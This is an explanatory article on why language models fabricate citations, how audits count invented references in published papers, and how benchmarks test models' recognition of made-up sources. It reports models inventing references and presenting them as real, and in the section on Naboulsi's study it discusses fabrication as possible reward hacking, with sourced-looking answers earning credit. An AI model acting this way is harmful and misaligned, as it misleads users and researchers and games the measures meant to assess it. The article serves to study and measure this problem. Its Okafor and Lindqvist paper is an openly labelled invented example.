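# How language models recognise invented citations and the limits of their factual knowledge

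## Invented citations, knowledge boundaries and calibration

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by predicting one word or part of a word at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. When a user asks for evidence, a model sometimes cites an article, court case or book that does not exist. This is called a fabricated citation. A citation error is a reference to a real work that gets a detail wrong, such as the year or the spelling of an author's name, and a reader can usually correct it. Fabrication is a form of hallucination, the usual term for false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact. Studies often report a hallucination rate, the share of responses that contain such content, but they differ in which responses they include in the total.

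Invented references are also a convenient way to test how well a model's answers reflect the limits of its knowledge. Many factual claims take real work to verify, but a catalogue search will usually show whether a paper exists.

### How a reference comes out with no paper behind it

In pretraining, the first of two stages in building a language model, developers adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned, until it gives high probability to the words that come next in the training text. The result is a base model. To write, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, the software picks one, and the cycle repeats. This cycle includes no check against a library catalogue. The training text contains a great many references with the same sequence of surname, year, title and journal, so the model learns that format very well, but it may learn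 little or nothing about any one rarely cited paper. It can then fill the format with likely surnames and a likely title, producing a reference that looks as good as a real one.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama gave three different but believable titles, with the years 2002, 2005 and 2007. All the titles and years were wrong.

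Their explanation is statistical. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but no pattern predicts a person's birthday or the title of a dissertation, so a model has little basis for getting such a fact right if it appeared once or never in the training text. They argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. The result applies to base models that fit their training text well. It does not make hallucination unavoidable, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

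Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. Kalai and colleagues accept that this can reduce some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions, but they argue that the tests used to rank models encourage guessing. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with one chance in ten of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, while an admission of ignorance scores zero. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that training on their preferences passes this bias to the model.

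Some experimental evidence on citations suggests the same thing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compares base and post-trained versions of the same open models. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained versions, but not in the base models as a group. Naboulsi treats the rewards of post-training as only a possible cause, because simply obeying the request for sources could produce the same result.

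### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

The claim that a model "knows what it doesn't know" can mean any of four things, and a model can be good at one of them and poor at another.

A model can avoid inventing references if the works it cites in its own output exist, and if it doesn't make any up when it has few or none to offer.

A question such as "What did this paper find?" presupposes that the paper exists. To notice an invented reference in its input, the model has to challenge that presupposition before it does anything else. But a real paper that appeared after training, or that only five people have ever cited, may leave no more trace in the model's parameters than an invented one. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, a test built on made-up terms and names, conclude that non-existent concepts can stand in for rare real ones when researchers study how models behave. Unless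 the model can look the paper up, "I know of no such paper" is therefore a more defensible reply than "there is no such paper".

Declining a question that one cannot answer is a broader task than recognising an invented citation. Some questions are unanswerable because the premise is false, information is missing, or nobody knows the answer. Others have a good answer that lies outside a particular model's knowledge boundary, the line between what that model can answer correctly from its own parameters and what it cannot. The boundary differs from model to model and applies to closed-book use, in which the model has no search tool and no documents to read. Researchers have several competing formal definitions, but this plain one is enough to start with.

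A model abstains when it declines to answer, admits ignorance or points out that the thing in question does not seem to exist. A model that abstained on every question would never accept an invented citation, but it would be useless. Abstention therefore needs to be selective, covering what is unknown to the model or non-existent while leaving the model to answer what it knows. Jung and Gonen found that the models which abstained most on made-up concepts also tended to abstain relatively often on real ones, so part of their apparent caution was indiscriminate.

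The remaining ability is calibration, which means stating a confidence that matches accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, so it can't be judged from one. A well-calibrated model can still fabricate. If a model offers a hundred references, marks each as 20% likely to exist, and twenty are real, it is perfectly calibrated on those references even though the other eighty are fake.

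### One invented paper in four prompts

Okafor and Lindqvist (2019), "Overnight Sleep and the Recall of Ward Routes in Hospital Porters", is a paper invented for this example. The accompanying claim, that people remember new material better after a night's sleep, has good support in real research. A user can present the citation and the claim to a closed-book model in four ways.

| Prompt | A good response | A bad response |
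|---|---|---|
| Does this paper exist? | The model knows of no such paper and suggests a catalogue search | Confirmation that it exists, perhaps with a journal name added |
| Summarise its findings. | The model does not recognise the paper, gives no findings, and offers to work from the text if the user has it | A fluent summary, complete with a number of porters and an effect |
| This paper shows that sleep helps people remember new material. Is that true? | The claim is broadly right on other evidence; the model does not know the paper | "Yes, as Okafor and Lindqvist showed", or a denial of the claim because the source looks doubtful |
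| Give me sources on sleep and memory in hospital porters. | Real works only, or an admission that the model knows none on porters, with real works on sleep and memory in general | A list that includes Okafor and Lindqvist, or another paper of the same sort |

Asking a model whether something exists is the easiest test, because the user has already raised the doubt, whereas asking for a summary implies that the thing exists. Jung and Gonen put both kinds of question to six small open models and counted every response except an abstention as a hallucination. The models hallucinated 16.2% of the time when asked whether a made-up term or name existed and 33.4% when asked what it meant, so testing only the first kind of question would have understated the problem.

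A prompt that cites a source for a claim calls for two judgements, one on the claim and one on the source, and a model can get either wrong. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) attached real and fabricated citations to true and false claims. In all seven models they tested, adding a fabricated citation to a true claim raised the hallucination rate by 3 to 22 percentage points compared with true claims that had no citation. These rates exclude refusals, which were rare.

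When the user asks for sources, the prompt contains no invented citation for the model to recognise. A fake such as Okafor and Lindqvist would have to come from the model itself, so a model that succeeds on the other prompts may still fail on this one. The table also omits calibration, which has to be measured over many cases. A tester could mix a few hundred real papers with a few hundred invented ones and ask the model how likely each one is to exist. If the model is well calibrated, about 30% of the papers it gives a 30% chance will be real.

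### Two audits of published papers

Invented references now appear in the scientific literature. CBS News reports in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* that Maxim Topaz of the Columbia School of Nursing was using an AI app to polish one of his own papers when the app inserted a fake citation. Several layers of peer review missed it before an editor caught it.

Topaz and colleagues later audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers and published the result as a research letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. The papers dated from January 2023 to February 2026 and came from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a US archive of full-text articles. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure. For each reference with an identifier, an automated system fetched the identifier's record and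 compared it with the details in the citing paper. After filters removed likely false alarms, the system searched for the mismatched references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team counted a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of them, and as a reference error if the work existed under another identifier.

The audit flagged 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, the rate held at about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers through 2023, began to climb in mid-2024, and reached 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 to one in 277, or about 36 per 10,000.

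The system's precision was 91%, so roughly one flag in eleven was a false alarm. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the team did not estimate how many fabrications the system missed, and checked only the 97.1 million references, out of 125.6 million, that had a PubMed identifier.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 111 million references from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers not yet peer reviewed, and from a sample of PubMed Central. They searched for each title in a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, accepting near matches so that a typo would not make a real paper look invented. A language model then removed news articles and other non-academic items and corrected badly extracted titles. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the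 1.54% of references that still had no match.

Many of the titles that failed even this search belonged to real works that the databases had missed, so Zhao and colleagues did not label any individual reference as fabricated. They treated the share of unmatched titles before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as the baseline error rate and counted only the increase above it. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references in arXiv, 0.21% in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers mainly social science. Their total of 146,932 excess references for 2025 is partly a projection, because the data end in August and they used a fitted growth curve to estimate the remaining months. *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, also describes a manual check in which students searched the web for 100 unmatched references from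 each repository. In all four repositories, the share that the students judged non-existent agreed with the statistical estimate within its margin of error.

Both audits cover PubMed Central, but their counts there differ widely. Zhao and colleagues put the excess at 8,140 references for August 2025 alone, about twice what the *Lancet* audit flagged in more than three years. Method probably explains much of the gap, because the *Lancet* audit excluded references with no identifier, while Zhao and colleagues needed only a title. The *Lancet* figure is best read as a count of specific suspected cases, and the larger figure as an estimate of scale.

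Badalova and Mayr (2026) compare the two audits in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* and point out that neither proves a language model wrote any particular reference. Topaz and colleagues name paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and deliberate misconduct as other possible sources, and they found two authors whose eleven papers in one surgical journal contained 15 fabricated references. The timing does fit language models, allowing for the months a paper takes to reach print. Zhao and colleagues also found more unmatched references in the arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, with a moderate correlation of 0.44. Both patterns hold across large groups of papers and make language models a likely major cause overall.

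Peer review removes few of these references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into their published versions and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated citations remained. Some then enter Google Scholar, which lists a growing number of works that match no real publication and appear there only because other papers cite them. A search hit is therefore weaker evidence that a work exists than it used to be. When Zhao and colleagues could find a work in no other form, they accepted it only if it had at least three citations or mentions.

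## Testing whether models notice an invented reference in a prompt

Someone may copy a citation from a published paper into a chatbot without knowing that the cited work does not exist. To test how a model responds, an evaluator invents references, attaches them to claims, and compares the answers with those to prompts that cite real works or none. A careless choice at any of these steps can make the test measure something other than recognition.

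### Building the prompts

The evaluator first invents a reference and confirms that no such work exists. A specific title makes this easier because the evaluator can search for it as an exact phrase. Databases miss some real works, as the audits of published papers showed, and a search can fail before it finishes. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) looked up the citations in model answers and recorded unfinished searches separately from completed searches that found nothing.

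The evaluator then writes a sentence that attributes a claim to the reference, choosing a claim already known to be true or false. If invented references appeared only with false claims, it would be hard to tell whether a model rejected a claim because of the reference or because the claim was false. The evaluator therefore varies the claim and the reference independently. For example, the evaluator takes a true claim (people remember new material better after a night's sleep) and a false one (they remember it worse), and attributes each once to the invented paper by Okafor and Lindqvist and once to a real paper.

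The test should also present both claims without a citation. Models get many claims wrong even without one, so the citation's effect is the difference from this baseline.

The evaluator also has to decide what counts as noticing. If the score depends only on the model's verdict about the claim, a model that accepts a true claim along with its fake source will score well, while one that spots the fake but then doubts the claim will score badly. The evaluator therefore needs to score recognition separately, recording how often the model flags invented references as unfamiliar and how often it wrongly flags real ones.

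### The four conditions of AuthorityBench

The rise of 3 to 22 percentage points mentioned earlier comes from AuthorityBench, a benchmark (a standard set of test items) that Khurana and colleagues built on this design. It has 220,564 prompts based on 110,282 claims from four existing datasets: FEVER for general knowledge, SciQ for science, MedMCQA for medicine and CaseHOLD for law. FEVER consists of short factual statements labelled true or false. The other three contain multiple-choice questions, so the researchers joined each question to its correct answer or to a wrong one. They combined true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, which gave four conditions of about 55,000 prompts each. Every claim also had a version with no citation.

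Each citation consists of an author's surname, a venue such as a journal, and a year. For the fabricated ones, the researchers drew surnames from a list sorted by country and venues from a pool of 480, divided into four tiers of prestige. Half the citations came from the same field as the claim and half from another. Forty templates varied the wording, from "According to [source]" at the start of a sentence to a footnote.

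Three small open models answered the whole set. Four others answered a balanced sample of 15,000 prompts because of cost or access limits. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, classified each response as hallucinated or not, using the correct label for the claim and the details of the source. The hallucination rate is the share of responses classified as hallucinated, excluding refusals, which made up less than 2% of responses.

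Two researchers also annotated 1,500 responses by hand to check the judge. The paper reports 90.7% agreement between annotators and a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. It doesn't specify whether the kappa is for agreement between the two annotators or between them and the judge.

The table gives hallucination rates from the 15,000-prompt sample, in per cent, with the rise that the paper reports for true claims.

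| Model | True claim, no citation | True claim, fabricated citation | Reported rise (points) | False claim, no citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 43.8 | 22.3 | 39.9 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6 | 37.3 | 19.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1 | 47.1 | 15.0 | 17.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5 | 22.7 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9 | 40.6 | 3.8 | 21.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0 | 24.1 | 3.7 | 42.2 |
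| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0 | 16.3 | 3.2 | 19.4 |

For the three models that answered the full set, the reported rise is up to one point smaller than the difference between the two columns. Larger models did not reliably change less. GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were among the models that changed most, while the small Gemma 3 4B changed little.

On false claims, a fabricated citation lowered the hallucination rates of Llama, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude by between 6.5 points (Claude) and 13.9 points (Llama). It raised the rates of the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini by up to 4.6 points, and barely changed DeepSeek's.

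The prestige of the venue made no systematic difference, and an invented article in *Nature* had about the same effect as one in an obscure journal. Within each model, the rates for the four prestige tiers differed by between 0.5 and 3.7 points. The regional origin of the author's surname also made little difference, and older citations were only slightly more harmful than recent ones. The wording of the citation mattered more. "According to [source]" was the riskiest or second riskiest format in five of the seven models, and a bare surname and year was the safest in six.

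### Deference or general doubt

Khurana and colleagues' description of the errors on true claims as a failure of reasoning "under authority pressure" does not fit the direction of the errors well. A model that deferred to a source supporting a true claim would accept the claim more readily and make fewer mistakes, but Llama, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude made more.

These are also the three models that rejected more false claims. The simplest account is that a citation made them more likely to reject any claim, true or false. That would raise errors on true claims and lower them on false ones, even if the models' ability to tell the two apart stayed the same. The null result for prestige also counts against deference, since a model that deferred to authority should give more weight to *Nature*. A general shift towards doubt does not explain the results for the Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, because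 their errors increased on both kinds of claim.

Some of the added doubt could come from models partly recognising that the reference is invented, but the scoring can't show this. The judge labels whether a response is wrong about the claim, and the benchmark doesn't separately record whether the response calls the reference unfamiliar. A model that doubted a true claim because its citation seemed suspicious would score worse than one that accepted both. The rates in the table therefore don't measure how often models fail to notice an invented reference.

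Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by between 2.8 points (DeepSeek) and 15.6 points (GPT 5.4 mini). Fabricated citations raised them by 3.2 and 19.6 points in the same two models, so most of the increase in these models occurred whether or not the cited work existed. The researchers conclude that the presence of a citation is part of the problem.

The similarity may be partly because the citations had no titles. Without a title, real and fabricated references look much alike, and the model has very little to recognise. An invented combination of a common surname, a large journal and a year may even match a real paper by chance. A test with full titles could show a wider gap between real and fabricated references.

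The comparison between real and fabricated citations is weakest in general knowledge, where hallucination rates for true claims with fabricated citations were highest, ranging from 35% to almost 78% across the models. The claims in this domain, about a fifth of the total, come from FEVER, which draws on Wikipedia and includes no academic citations. The researchers instead borrowed the author, venue and year of real publications in science, medicine and law, so a "real" citation here belongs to a work that has nothing to do with the claim.

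A mismatch between claim and source may itself cause errors, for example when a medical journal is cited for a fact about a pop group. In most combinations of model and domain, citations from another field led to more hallucinations than citations from the same field. For legal claims, DeepSeek's hallucination rate was 7.0% with legal citations and 35.7% with citations from other fields. But the citation's field made almost no difference to Claude's rate, so mismatch can't explain its 77% hallucination rate on general knowledge.

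The figures published by Khurana and colleagues contradict one of their headline statements, that a true claim with a fabricated citation was the worst condition in every model. Gemma 3 4B hallucinated on 24.1% of those prompts but on 42.2% of false claims with no citation. For DeepSeek the figures were 16.3% and 19.4%. Adding a fabricated citation to false claims raised Gemma's error rate further and left DeepSeek's nearly unchanged, so both models also did worse on false claims than on true ones when the citation was fabricated. The figures for the other five models are consistent with the statement.

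### FalseCite, an earlier test with false claims only

FalseCite, first presented in 2025, was a forerunner of AuthorityBench. To build it, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues took about 82,000 false claims from FEVER and SciQ and attributed them to sources that did not contain them (*Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, 2026). In one version they chose the sources at random, and in another they matched them to the claims by topic.

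| Model | No citation | Random source | Source on a similar topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 62.5% | 77.9% | 70.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 53.3% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0% | 63.6% | 61.0% |

The percentages are shares of all responses, including those the judge could not classify. GPT-4o-mini began with the lowest rate and had by far the largest increase. Khurana and colleagues found the opposite for the later GPT 5.4 mini, which rejected more false claims when they came with a fabricated citation. The two tests used different models, wording and judges, so the contrast doesn't show that newer models have improved.

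FalseCite's judge was GPT-4.1, which identified hallucinations correctly 75.2% of the time on a separate benchmark. It had no internet access, so it couldn't check whether a source had published a statement. In one example from Mao and colleagues, the judge passed a response that cited a *Wall Street Journal* article the newspaper never published, because the claim was true and the source plausible. But it marked responses with wholly implausible citations as hallucinated. Random pairing produces more implausible citations, so the way the judge treated them may explain part of the difference in results between random sources and sources on a similar topic.

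FalseCite's citations are also a poor test of whether models recognise invented references. A typical one puts "Experts at PopCulture.com claim that" before a false statement. The outlet exists, and the prompt names no article that a model could recognise as invented. FalseCite measures how models respond to false attribution, which is a related problem.

### Checking legal citations

Neither benchmark includes a question about the reference itself. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) ask 21 closed-book models about references directly, using 23,646 items built from 1,000 real US court opinions. In three of the five tasks, the model has to name cases or supply citations. No model scored above 7 out of 100 when it had to produce the citations in an opinion. The other two tasks give the model a citation to check.

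In the error-detection task, the model is given a paragraph of legal analysis containing one citation. The researchers left some paragraphs unchanged and altered the citation's volume, page or reporter (the published series of court decisions) in others. One paragraph cites *Commonwealth v. Smith* as 972 S.W.2d 485, when the correct volume is 973. Nothing else in the paragraph reveals the error, so the model can detect it only by recalling the correct number.

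In the verification task, a lawyer asks whether a particular case supports a legal principle. For the incorrect versions, the researchers replaced the right case with another picked at random from their set.

Scores ranged from 41 to 76 out of 100 for error detection and from 67 to 96 for verification. Chen and colleagues conclude that models check citations better than they produce them, but the marking scheme makes this comparison less reliable. A fully correct response earns five marks. Wrongly flagging a correct citation earns two, as does spotting an error without correcting it properly, and missing an error earns one. A model that called every citation wrong and never corrected any would score 40 out of 100. In error detection, 16 of the 21 models scored between 41 and 48.

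If half the paragraphs contain no error, a model that always answered "no error" would average 60. Only SaulLM-54B, a model with extra training on legal text, scored higher, at 76. Two small models derived from DeepSeek-R1 scored about 58 and 59, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 45. Their lead over Claude more likely comes from a tendency to approve whatever they read than from better knowledge of law reports.

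All 21 models scored above 60 on verification, but reading comprehension may be enough for that task. In the published example, the question describes a Utah Supreme Court ruling in a probate case, names the case, and then asks whether a Kansas case about a hospital authority supports the principle. A careful reader could reject the Kansas case and supply the right one without knowing any law. This would help explain why Mistral-7B scored highest, at 96, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.

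The errors in these tasks are altered details and misapplied real cases. The tasks are useful for testing a legal assistant, but a good score is no evidence that a model would notice an invented case.

### Asking who wrote it

An older approach is to question the model more than once. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) first asked six models to list existing books and papers on 200 computer science topics, which produced 1,000 titles per model, many of them invented. They searched Bing for each title as an exact phrase and labelled it hallucinated if the search found no results. Four computer scientists checked 100 of the labels for GPT-4, and each agreed with at least 99.

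The researchers then tested whether the same model could tell its real titles from its invented ones. They first asked it directly whether each reference existed, collected ten answers to each version of the question, and used the share of yeses as a score. They also tested it indirectly by asking in three separate sessions who the authors were, then had the model estimate how much the lists of names overlapped.

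For one title, "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", the model listed four authors in one session and three entirely different ones in another. This inconsistency suggests that the model had no stored link between the title and any authors.

Indirect questions help because a model's repeated answers are much less likely to agree by chance. A yes-or-no question has only two possible answers, and a model biased towards yes can give the same wrong one ten times. Far more author lists are possible, so a model that is guessing tends to give a different one each time. Agrawal and colleagues took the idea from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask them to describe what they saw.

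The question "Who wrote this?" presupposes that the work exists, and the PhantomBench results showed that models invent answers more readily when a question assumes the work is real. The method also makes use of this weakness, because the evaluator wants the model to answer and treats the variation between its answers as evidence.

The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Indirect questions worked better than direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, but not for GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, where indirect questions scored 0.878 and the plainest direct question scored 0.887. Averaging the two methods gave the best result for every model, though neither method worked well on the smaller Llama 2 models.

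Some invented titles pass the indirect test because they suggest an obvious author. GPT-4 invented *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and attributed it in all three sessions to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. In two sessions out of three, it also attributed an invented title on exploratory data analysis to John Tukey, who wrote the classic book on that subject. The opposite mistake occurs when a model can reproduce a real title but not its author's name. Its guesses then vary, and the real work looks invented.

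An evaluator can ask the same questions about a reference a user has pasted in. The success rates may not carry over, because the 2023 experiment used titles the models had generated themselves, and models may rate titles from outside as more or less plausible. Asking repeatedly also takes more computation than asking once, and Agrawal and colleagues called their procedure "impractically expensive".

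### Invented details in clinical questions

Medical researchers have run similar tests with made-up clinical details. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) gave six models 300 clinical cases, each with one fabricated detail. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a blood test for "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign".

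The scoring comes closer to measuring recognition than AuthorityBench's does. Omar and colleagues counted a response as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the fabricated detail, whatever else it got right. Hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82% across models and prompting methods. Adding a cautionary instruction to the prompt lowered the average from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the output is, made no significant difference. However, every case contained a fabrication, so the lower rates don't show whether the instruction also made the models doubt real tests and symptoms.

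Allaf and Ozcan tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, without search. Of their 100 questions about orthodontics, 55 contained nothing false, 25 included an invented detail among real ones, such as a non-existent brand of brace, and 20 asked directly about an invented thing. Only three of the 45 fabrications were citations.

The researchers found hallucinations in 449 of the 500 responses, but this count is a poor measure of whether the models noticed the invented items. It includes answers to ordinary questions, and the most common fault was a citation in the model's own answer that the researchers could not verify. They classified 65 responses as containing something that could affect treatment, most often because the model had described an invented procedure as if it were real.

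Allaf and Ozcan used a program to find responses that accepted an invented item. It searched for 36 patterns of cautious wording, and they counted a response of at least 500 characters with none of these patterns as elaborating on the invention. The rule is easy to apply and consistent, but it can misclassify general caution as recognition. For example, a response might describe a non-existent brace in detail and add that results may vary between patients, without questioning whether the brace exists. A stricter rule would count a response as recognition only if it identifies the invented item and says that the model does not recognise it.

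## Testing whether models invent references when asked for sources

A model that rejects an invented reference in a prompt may still invent one when a user asks for sources. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 listed invented titles as existing works, then distinguished them fairly well from real ones when asked about them directly.

A model asked to supply a reference has to write every part itself, whereas a model asked to check one has the whole title in the prompt and only has to answer yes or no.

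When a model is asked for sources, the evaluator has to look up every reference it gives, and any mistake in the search affects the result. In AuthorityBench, by contrast, Khurana and colleagues knew which citations were fake because they had fabricated those themselves.

### Questions with a well-known source, an obscure one or none

Naboulsi's study is the most useful one for separating the effect of the request from the effect of the model's training. It is a single-author preprint. Naboulsi works for a company called Sparq but paid for the research himself. He pre-registered the study, filing his hypotheses and analysis rules before querying any model.

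The test uses 900 questions about sources, divided equally among academic research, medicine and US federal case law. A third of the questions have a well-known source, such as an academic paper with more than 1,000 citations. Another third have a real but obscure source, with between 2 and 49 citations. The rest have no correct source, so any citation a model gives is fabricated. All the real sources date from before 2023, so every model could have learned about them.

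Naboulsi checked in two steps that the sources in the last group did not exist. He first searched for each candidate title in Crossref, OpenAlex, PubMed and CourtListener, an archive of US court opinions. He rejected any candidate with a match, even one that differed by a few characters.

A real work might still cover the same subject under a differently worded title. In the second step he therefore used SPECTER, a program that converts a paper into a list of numbers so that similar papers get similar lists. He rejected any candidate whose similarity to one of the top five results of a title search was at least 0.85 out of 1. In a test, this step rejected all 30 pairs of near-duplicates, but also three of six pairs that were related but different. Its mistakes therefore tend to discard usable questions rather than let real works through.

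### The effect of asking for citations

Naboulsi put the questions to twelve checkpoints, or saved versions of a model from different points in its training. The base models were OLMo 2 and two sizes of Llama 3.1, and each had three later versions. The first had learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), the second had also trained on judgements about which of two answers was better, and the third was the finished assistant. Comparing versions of the same base model shows what changes during post-training.

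Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, producing 43,200 answers in total. One prompt was the question alone. The others added a request for at least two academic citations, a request for at least three detailed paragraphs, or a statement that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if it had at least one fabricated citation, and as clean if it had no citations. He left out the few answers whose citations he could not confirm as real or fabricated, and counting them as fabricated changed none of his conclusions.

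The table gives the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation, after statistical adjustment for differences between models and between questions.

| Checkpoints | Bare question | Asked for citations | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original twelve, base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Original twelve, post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
| Expanded set of fifteen, base | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
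| Expanded set of fifteen, post-trained | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 |

In the original set, asking for sources raised fabrication in post-trained models and lowered it in base models. The difference between the two changes, called an interaction, was 47.8 percentage points, compared with 41.5 in the expanded set.

The base models have low rates because they often ignore instructions and most of them rarely cite anything, not because they are cautious. Across all four prompts, the OLMo 2 base model gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76% for the finished assistant.

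Naboulsi expanded the set after discovering that he had tested only 12 of the 23 checkpoints he had registered. The additions included the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, whose fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations, as it did in post-trained models. The rates of the other three base models fell, and Naboulsi could not explain the difference. The rise in post-trained models is therefore a firmer finding than the fall in base models.

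### Longer answers and more citations

Asking for citations might increase fabrication simply because it leads to longer answers, which have more room for references. The request for three detailed paragraphs, which doesn't mention sources, tests this. In the original post-trained checkpoints, 45.5% of these long answers contained a fabricated citation, compared with 73.8% of the answers to the citation request. Length can therefore account for only part of the effect.

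The number of citations matters more. Answers to the citation request averaged 1.48 citations, compared with 0.97 for long answers. An answer counts as fabricated if it contains at least one fake, so extra citations raise the rate even if each is no more likely to be fake. For example, if every citation had an independent 40% chance of being invented, 40% of answers with one citation would contain a fake, compared with 64% of answers with two. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations in the expanded set, the interaction became much smaller but did not disappear.

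The effect of the request also depended on the type of question. The next table gives unadjusted rates for the original twelve checkpoints, with base and post-trained versions combined.

| Source asked about | Bare question | Asked for citations | Asked for a long answer | Told uncertainty is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 16.2% | 44.9% | 13.8% | 11.4% |
| Obscure but real | 29.4% | 50.9% | 30.3% | 8.2% |
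| None exists | 55.0% | 60.8% | 68.1% | 13.9% |

The citation request had its largest effect where models were most likely to know a real source, possibly because the prompt required at least two citations. A model might recall a famous paper and invent a second.

When no source existed, more than half the answers contained a fabrication even when the prompt didn't ask for citations. Asking for a long answer led to more fabrication than asking for citations. These questions ask about something that does not exist, and post-trained models sometimes repeated the false premise, so some of the invented sources may have come from the questions.

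Telling models that uncertainty was acceptable reduced fabrication for all three types of question. But it also cut the share of answers with any citation from 67.7% to 31.9%, and these rates do not show how many real sources the models withheld.

### A broad rise, and a prediction that failed

For questions with an obscure source, the estimated fabrication rate across all four prompts rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the finished assistants. Naboulsi presents these figures in the abstract as the effect of post-training "across the board", although they cover only questions with obscure sources. The unadjusted rates for all questions rose by a similar amount, for example from 9.4% to 52.8% in the smaller Llama family. In the expanded set, the rate for obscure sources rose from 8.1% to 44.8%.

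Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most for these obscure sources. He reasoned that if models invent references only because they can't recall real ones, they should behave similarly whether a source is obscure or non-existent. If training had taught them to invent sources where this was most tempting, they should do so especially when a real source existed but they couldn't recall it.

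Contrary to the prediction, fabrication rose about as steeply for obscure sources as for well-known ones on the original twelve checkpoints. The test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he had registered, so this result alone was weak evidence. With fifteen checkpoints the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

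### Errors in the scoring

Naboulsi first looked up each citation in bibliographic databases, then had a language model with web search review those the databases had not confirmed as real. To test this procedure, he chose a sample of 150 citations with many fabrications and labelled them by hand, but no second person checked his labels. The procedure was right about 72% of the time, while calling every citation real would have been right 55% of the time. It caught 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of the citations it called fabricated really were.

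He originally planned to accept every citation that the databases had labelled real. But when he checked 20 of these, he judged eight to be fabricated. He had the model review 6,852 more, and it labelled about 27% as fabricated. The results above include this correction. Without it, the interaction falls to 33.5 points on twelve checkpoints and 28.9 on fifteen, which is still substantial.

The judging model also began labelling more citations as fabricated about halfway through. The share rose from 37% to 49% and stayed there, although the mix of questions and models had hardly changed. Naboulsi never found the cause, but he found no evidence that the shift affected the training stages differently. Exact rates such as 56.7% are therefore uncertain, but such errors are unlikely to explain the large difference between base and post-trained models.

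### Reward for looking sourced, or plain instruction-following

One explanation for the rise is that post-training rewards answers that look well sourced. If the person or program comparing two answers never checks the references, a fabricated citation earns as much credit as a real one. This would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while failing at what it is meant to measure. It also fits Kalai and colleagues' more general argument that grading rewards guessing.

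Naboulsi built a simple scoring program to test whether such a reward would favour post-trained models. It scored answers on the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and venues looked, but not on whether the works existed. The finished OLMo 2 assistant's answer scored higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs. This advantage almost disappeared when both answers had the same number of citations. A reward for the number of citations would therefore favour the assistant, but the test doesn't show that any developer used one.

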